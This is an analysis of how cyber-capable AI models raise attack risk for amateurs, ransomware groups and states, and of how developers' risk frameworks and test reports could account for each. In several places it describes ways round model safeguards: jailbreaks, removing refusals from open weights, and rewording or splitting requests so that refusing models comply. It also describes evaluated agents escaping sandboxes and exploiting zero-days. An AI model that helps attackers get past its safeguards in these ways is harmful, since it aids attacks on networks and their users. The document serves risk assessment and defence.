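Governments and developers restrict access to strong models partly to gain time before attackers have anything similar. Riegler and colleagues argue that such restrictions are necessary but not enough, because hacking ability depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself. They first posted their paper in May 2026, and a later version discusses the US government's use of export controls that June to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

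Anthropic understood that the reason for the order was a jailbreak, essentially a request for a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic was right about the flaws, the suspension kept very little from attackers, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in making that claim.

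Riegler and colleagues agree that restrictions give defenders time, but think the benefit is narrow. Keeping one model away from attackers delays particular attacks on particular products, but similar abilities soon appear in other models. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, AISI found that another developer's model performed about as well.

That example is weaker evidence about criminals than it looks, because the second model was also closed. It shows that another company had caught up, but not that attackers could use either model. Risky Biz's June 2026 commentary, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes a better comparison by using open-weight models. But it cites a test in which one of them, Kimi 2.5, was competitive on structured security tasks and worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it could do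 those last two things, so this evidence doesn't make the debate moot.

Another objection is that the typical attacker lacks the expertise to build effective software around a weak model, so he depends on having a strong one, and restricting strong models holds him back. The paper's own experiment supports this. Its small model triggered none of the nine planted flaws without handmade parts that had taken the researchers months of work. Riegler and colleagues accept that the barrier is "real for the median actor", but reply that policy is aimed at states, organised crime and other persistent attackers, who can build such software, and that anyone can reuse it once somebody publishes it.

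Despite this reply, the objection still holds for amateurs. Recent results strengthen it, because the newest models supply much of the missing expertise. The Astra models built and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, with no guidance beyond the goal. Access to such a model would therefore help the least skilled attackers most, and withholding it makes the most difference to them. Riegler and colleagues did not test larger models and make no claim about whether one would need the handmade parts.

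Restriction therefore holds back the typical attacker roughly until open-weight models catch up. Those months mainly help defenders who use them to find and fix their weaknesses before an open-weight model reaches Astra's level. In a May 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected some systems to keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number to become more vulnerable.

### The well-funded ransomware group

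A criminal group at the top of RAND's OC3 category, with ten professionals and $1 million, can't count on stealing a developer's weights or getting the developer's help. But it can do most of what a state can do with an open-weight model, including training away the refusals, running the model privately and assigning experts to check its work. The main difference is that it gets similar capabilities several months later than a state that has the frontier model.

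Zero Energy's goal also suits a ransomware group better than a spy service. An intruder who controls a network's Windows systems can lock many machines at once, whereas a spy service would still have most of its work to do. A ransomware group reveals itself at the end anyway, so it only has to keep defenders from stopping it before then. Weak evasion would still be a problem on a well-monitored network, but the group can choose companies whose networks nobody monitors at night.

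Evidence is growing that criminal groups already use AI for serious attacks. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a case that Google reported in May. Criminals were preparing to attack many targets at once with a zero-day exploit, and Google concluded with high confidence that they had developed it with AI's help. This is stronger evidence of ability than a phishing email, because writing an exploit for an unknown flaw used to require considerable skill. The case doesn't establish how much of the work the AI did or whether the group could have developed the exploit without it.

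RUSI notes that most documented criminal activity has so far involved closed models. Providers can report only what happens on their own services, so documented cases probably understate criminals' use of open-weight models. Criminals may also prefer closed models, despite their safeguards, because they work better.

Until an open-weight model catches up with GPT-6.2 Astra, the Astra results indicate what a ransomware group may soon be able to do. After that, they will be a reasonable estimate of what the group can do against a similar, unmonitored network. The estimate may be low, because AISI did not let a human expert help. At Astra's median cost of $168 per run, a group with $1 million could pay for almost 6,000 runs, but it would run out of suitable targets or people to collect the ransoms long before that.

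### Many attackers with little skill

Testers measure how often a model breaks into one chosen network. A low success rate is an obstacle for a state that wants to break into a particular ministry's network. But many criminals will accept any victim who pays, so a model that usually fails can still be worth using for them.

In a made-up example, suppose 10,000 amateurs each attack five small companies a year, and a new open-weight model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 1%. Their successful break-ins rise from 50 to 500. A state service that carries out 100 operations and improves its success rate from 80% to 85% gets five more successful break-ins. Each of the state's successes might do far more damage, but the amateurs account for 450 of the 455 additional break-ins.

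A normal cyber test could easily miss that increase. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a tester who runs it ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. The tester would then report a failure, even though the model had made the amateurs ten times as successful. Difficult ranges make missing the increase more likely, because the companies amateurs attack are often much less secure than Zero Energy.

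Tests without a human operator can also hide who gains most. An expert working with an agent may improve its results considerably, so testing the agent alone understates what the expert could do with it. A beginner adds little, so the same test measures fairly directly what a beginner could achieve. AISI gave the Astra models one goal and left them to work, which a beginner with the same models and equipment could also have done. As models need less supervision, beginners' results should move closer to experts', and beginners would then gain more because they started from almost nothing.

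This is a plausible argument, but the evidence for it is mostly expert judgement. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible. The NCSC, as quoted by RUSI, likewise expects open-source and commercial models to lower the barrier to entry for a widening range of attackers. Neither measured how much a model helps beginners and experts. Experts might gain more from current models than beginners, since they know which results to trust and can rescue an agent that gets stuck.

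Thousands of people running the same open-weight model would also tend to find the same weaknesses in the same companies, so one security update could stop most of them at once. An amateur who breaks in still has to extract money and avoid arrest, which cyber ranges don't test. Small companies without security staff would remain the most exposed, because they are slow to install updates and least likely to notice an intruder.

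## From a test result to a risk judgement for each attacker

Amateurs, ransomware groups and states would get different results from the same model, but a developer usually has a single set of test scores when it decides whether to release it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every member company has published a framework for managing severe risks, including advanced cyber threats. These frameworks describe in some detail what a dangerous model could do, but most give little detail about who would use it.

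### How OpenAI gets from a score to a release

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests before releasing a model and fixes in advance the score on each test that would suggest a dangerous ability. It compiles the results in a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached a risk threshold or ask for more evidence, such as testing by human experts.

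For a model that reaches the High level, OpenAI also writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm and the protections against each. The group weighs the two reports and recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model at the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards even during development.

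The hacking score is only part of the assessment. It goes in the Capabilities Report, while the Safeguards Report covers whether an attacker could use the model's hacking ability. In the Safeguards Report, OpenAI can argue that the model's refusals withstand jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that it has given access only to people who won't abuse it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and it tightened security as a precaution while it continued testing. By 1 September it had stronger evidence. Astra had found and used two zero-days while being tested on 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system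 to get from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

OpenAI then classed Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. The rating describes what the model can do, while the release decision also takes the safeguards into account. A Critical rating therefore doesn't mean OpenAI expects its customers to be able to carry out such attacks.

The people who could misuse a model also change as it moves towards release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. The main human threats during research are thieves and disloyal employees, but after release they include anyone who can open an account, even though the model's test score may be the same.

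### Which attackers the frameworks name

The Forum's cyber report quotes its member companies' thresholds. The newest tests it lists date from 2025, so some companies may have reworded their thresholds since.

| Company and threshold | What the model can do | Attacker named |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help someone find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | A "moderately skilled actor", for example with undergraduate-level knowledge |
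| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | None |
| Probably Google DeepMind (the table omits the name), Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a company-sized network protected by best practice, from start to finish | None |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or help attack hardened targets in new ways | A low-skilled actor for the former, "a well-resourced and expert actor" for the latter |
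| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations | None |

Microsoft's framework is an exception to the Forum's general finding that the frameworks set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. It could rate a model as Critical for helping a state's experts, even if the model were of little use to anyone else. Amazon's threshold is about much less capable attackers, so a test result could cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

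Meta's threshold specifies the target rather than the attacker, and Meta gives full patching as an example of best practice. Zero Energy's patches were at least two months old, so the Astra models' success there would not clearly meet that threshold, whoever was using them.

OpenAI also publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The middle of its three cyber tiers repeats most of the High threshold but adds that the help goes to "small organizations", which suggests ransomware groups more than states. The top tier repeats the Critical conditions and doesn't specify a type of attacker.

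OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers help to "novice" actors, and one of its Critical conditions for biology covers help to an expert. When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it also asks whether a particular attacker could already cause the harm with the tools available in 2021. It therefore recognises that the same ability can matter more for some attackers than for others, but it has not built this into its cyber thresholds.

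#### Which variant to test

The Preparedness Framework calls for a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the tests in question, run at its highest settings with the best available scaffolding. This is meant to approximate everything that the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get the model to do. Testers should also adjust their methods to the attacker's likely access, for instance by training the model further if OpenAI plans to publish its weights.

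This principle is sound but hard to apply without knowing which attacker OpenAI has in mind. A state that had stolen Astra's weights could retrain the model, which a customer can't do.

The condition about refusals also applies to each test separately. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench with Daybreak Blue access easily meets it. With the same kind of access, Astra refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, so that result doesn't meet it. A developer therefore can't satisfy the condition just by choosing a variant with a suitable name.

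The Forum reports that developers often test at three points: before they add safety measures, after they add them, and as close to release as possible. Results from before the safety measures are most relevant to someone who could run the model privately, while results from the finished product are most relevant to someone with an account. Publishing both would help readers compare the risk from a state with the risk from an ordinary criminal, if the tasks were the same.

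### The two conditions for the Critical level

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems in real use and write working exploits "of all severity levels" for them, "without human intervention".
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan "novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

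Neither condition specifies who the attacker is. When describing the associated risk, OpenAI mentions "unilateral actors" who might hack military or industrial systems, but the term could mean a government or a single person.

Leaving the attacker out makes sense because, if a model really needs no human help, its user's skill matters much less, and almost anyone who could run it without safeguards would be dangerous. But the conditions miss a model that needs occasional expert help, which a state could supply but an amateur couldn't. Microsoft's wording, unlike OpenAI's, covers that case.

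When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, it described that level as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". This is looser than the formal wording, "without human intervention", because a person could still step in occasionally. OpenAI repeated the formal wording later in the same post, so it was probably only trying to simplify it. But the difference is important when comparing states with amateurs.

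Zero Energy is most relevant to the condition about new strategies. Help Net Security reports that the agents devised new techniques to solve the problems they met, without help. However, their goal, a single password hash, was narrower than the condition suggests, and the network lacked some of the protections a hardened target would have.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra under the old conditions. It was still using the Critical level in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a system card in which OpenAI assigns that level to both models.

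Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's ratings, so they can't show further improvement in hacking once a model reaches it. They also can't distinguish a model that only just meets one condition for Critical from a model that exceeds both. As more models reach Critical, decisions about them will depend more on judgements about attackers and safeguards.

### One test for everyone, or a test for each attacker

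#### The case for a single test

A developer could run one demanding test without safeguards and treat the result as the most that anyone could do with the model. This is cautious because it doesn't rely on guesses about who will attack or how well the safeguards will work. It also makes models easier to compare. Developers already differ in how they elicit capabilities, and separate assumptions about attackers would add another difference.

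The test is cheap to run once a suitable range exists. Twelve runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 in computing, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run. An experiment with human participants would need many hours of their time, and experts are expensive.

A single test is most useful when the model fails. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe cyber risks, even without safeguards. If that was right, it hardly mattered who had the models. When a model solves every completed run, the result no longer rules out any attacker, and the developer has to work out which attackers could repeat it.

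The result may not be an upper limit either. OpenAI treats any one-off measurement of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolding and other techniques keep improving. A developer that relies on a single test needs to leave a margin for attackers who do better, with its size depending on their resources.

#### The case for tests by attacker tier

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small share of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, and that the risk is often concentrated among a few highly capable attackers. If so, a test should resemble those attackers' operations, and frameworks that focus on beginners may miss much of the danger.

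Linder and colleagues base this claim on other publications and use it to support a method for deciding which requests a model should refuse. The claim also describes a time when serious attacks needed scarce experts, but models that work without supervision could spread the damage more widely. The Forum does not settle how to weigh help to many beginners against help to one attacker planning a very large attack.

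Tests for each tier of attacker would differ in the model, the people using it and the test conditions. For amateurs, testers could compare beginners using the public product, with its safeguards on, with beginners who had only a search engine. For a ransomware group, professionals could direct an open-weight model with its refusals removed. For a state, experts with a large budget could direct a helpful-only model against a network defended by a security team.

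The test for amateurs is the most practical, because testers can recruit beginners and give them the same product real amateurs would use. Such trials are still rare. The Forum lists more than 40 published cyber evaluations and marks only two, both from 2024, as measuring how much a model helps people. A public test for state attackers would be the hardest to make realistic, because testers would have to guess at a state's secret tools.

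A compromise is to run the inexpensive test once, then estimate the other conditions separately for each attacker. Other people could at least see any mistakes in those estimates and replace the numbers.

### A worked estimate for three attackers

A simple way to combine these judgements is to multiply four factors:

success = *a* × *c* × *s* × *d*

- *a* is the chance that the attacker has a model as able as the one tested.
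- *c* is the chance that the model cooperates throughout the operation.
- *s* is the success rate measured in the test.
- *d* is the chance that success carries over to a defended target.

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones having turned out in the attacker's favour. For example, *c* is the chance of cooperation for an attacker who already has the model. If the attacker does not have the model, the estimate is zero, whatever the test found. The formula covers only attacks that depend on the model, so a state that could break in without it would have a higher overall chance of success.

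#### What 12 successes in 12 runs establish

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, but its true success rate may be lower than 100%. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would have a 28% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is *p*^12. This chance is 5% when *p* is 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.78, and smaller for any lower rate. A cautious value for the true rate is therefore about 0.78, which statisticians call a one-sided 95% lower bound.

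The same calculation works for failures. A model that failed all 12 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 22%. In either case, twelve more runs would tighten the bound, but it would still apply only to runs on the same network under the same conditions.

#### The estimate with invented values

The values of *a*, *c* and *d* in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

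| Attacker | *a* | *c* | *s* | *d* | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that may have obtained the model | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.3 | 0.117 |
| Criminal using the public service | 1 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Criminal with an equally able open-weight model | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.156 |

The state might not have obtained the model, but if it has, it can remove the refusals. The criminal with an account certainly has access, but at some point the model will probably refuse or the provider will step in. The criminal with the open-weight model has neither problem, and the slightly lower *d* represents less skill at avoiding detection.

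The test supplies only *s*, which is the same for all three attackers. Raising it from 0.78 to 1 would increase the state's chance from 0.117 to 0.15 and the others' in the same proportion, so their order wouldn't change. Changing *c* has a much larger effect. If the public service's safeguards failed completely, the chance for the criminal using it would rise fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.234, moving him from last place to first.

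The state would rank above the criminal with the open-weight model if its chance of having the model were above two-thirds. A state whose own developers had handed over the model would have an *a* of 1 and a chance of 0.234. The criminal's *a* is zero until somebody releases an open-weight model that good. The state would therefore have ranked first in December 2026, but the criminal with the open-weight model could overtake it within months if the forecasts for such models are right.

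AISI warns that its Zero Energy results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Applying the 12 successes directly to the criminal with a public account would set *c* to 1, which in this example makes the criminal's chance of success 50 times too high.

#### Where the factors come from

It is easy to overestimate *c*, because published refusal rates usually describe single requests. If an operation needs 20 requests and the model has an independent 82% chance of complying with each, it will comply with all 20 in only about 2% of operations. But rewording can get past a refusal. Linder and colleagues give an example in which three leading models refused a request but complied when it was given a different introduction and asked for identical actions. A useful measurement of *c* would follow whole operations, including repeated attempts and account bans.

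Setting *c* to 1 for the state assumes that its engineers removed the refusals without damaging the model. If they damaged it, the measured *s* would be too high for the state's version.

Refusals may already have lowered the measured success rate, *s*. If a tested model refuses a necessary step in half of its runs, *s* will be at most 0.5. Multiplying *s* by *c* for the public service then counts some of the same refusals twice. For a state that has removed the refusals, *s* would be too low. Neither error matters much when the model succeeds every time, but both could be large for a model with a middling score.

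The factor *d* is the least certain because it covers several obstacles at once. An attacker with a 70% chance of getting in, a 60% chance of evading the security team, and a 70% chance that the real network is no harder than the simulated one would have a *d* of about 0.29. These numbers are also invented. Testers could replace the 60% with a measured value by adding a security team to the range.

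The four factors also affect one another. A state that spends two years stealing a model may end up with an old one, so a higher *a* can mean a lower *s*. A criminal who splits his requests into harmless pieces to raise *c* may lose some of the model's ability to plan. The formula can account for this only if the user re-estimates the later factors for each route to the model.

#### From the chance of success to risk

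Risk depends on the number of operations and the harm each would do, as well as the chance that one succeeds. With the values in the table, 100 operations by the state would produce about 12 successes on average, and 10,000 attempts through the public service would produce about 47.

The state's average is misleading, though, because the state has the model either for all of its operations or for none. The number of successes that depend on the model will realistically be either about 23 or zero, with an even chance of each. A defender who planned for the average would be preparing for an unlikely outcome.

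OpenAI defines severe harm differently in two of its documents. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI says the two documents serve different purposes, but an attack on a hospital group could easily count as severe under the second and not the first. Assessors who use the lower threshold have to consider many more attackers.

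OpenAI must also decide how strict to be when a competitor's model is available without similar protections. Its framework allows it to relax its safeguards then, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. In the example, a capable open-weight model already gives some criminals a chance of 0.156. OpenAI's safeguards can't reduce that, but they still hold back people who lack the hardware or skill to run that model. If OpenAI relaxed them until *c* reached 0.5, those people's chance would rise from 0.005 to 0.117.

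### What a test report should state

The Forum advises developers to state the assumptions in their threat models, including how capable the attackers are and what tools, skills and resources an attack requires. A published cyber test needs the same kind of detail so that readers can estimate the risk from a particular attacker.

| What to state | Factor it informs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
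| The variant tested, including its training | *s* | Readers can't tell whether it resembles the attacker's model |
| The safeguards still in place | *c* and *s* | Readers may count refusals twice or not at all |
| The number of refusals, including partial ones | *s* | A refused step looks like a lack of ability |
| The budget in tokens, time and money, and the number of runs | *s* | Readers can't judge whether an attacker could afford to do better, or how far chance affected the score |
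| The tools, prompts, extra training and human help | *s* | Readers can't adjust the score for an attacker with better or worse resources |
| The defenders, the protections and the agent's starting position | *d* | Success on an unwatched network looks like success anywhere |
| The assumed attacker and route to the model | *a* and *c* | Readers supply an attacker of their own, often a state |

Published accounts of Zero Energy describe the budget, the starting position and the missing defences well, but they do not make clear whether the models could still refuse.

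OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level specifies the form of access but not how many times Astra refused in the hacking tests that supported the rating. A count of zero would show that refusals had not lowered the scores.

Developers also need to describe the assumed attacker more specifically than "state". They could specify one of RAND's operational categories, how the attacker got the model, and how long after release. For example, if the attacker is a leading state running a standard operation with weights stolen on release day, the test should use a helpful-only model, expert operators and a budget of up to $10 million. If the attacker is a criminal with RAND's $1,000 amateur budget who opens an account on release day, the test should use the public product with every safeguard on.
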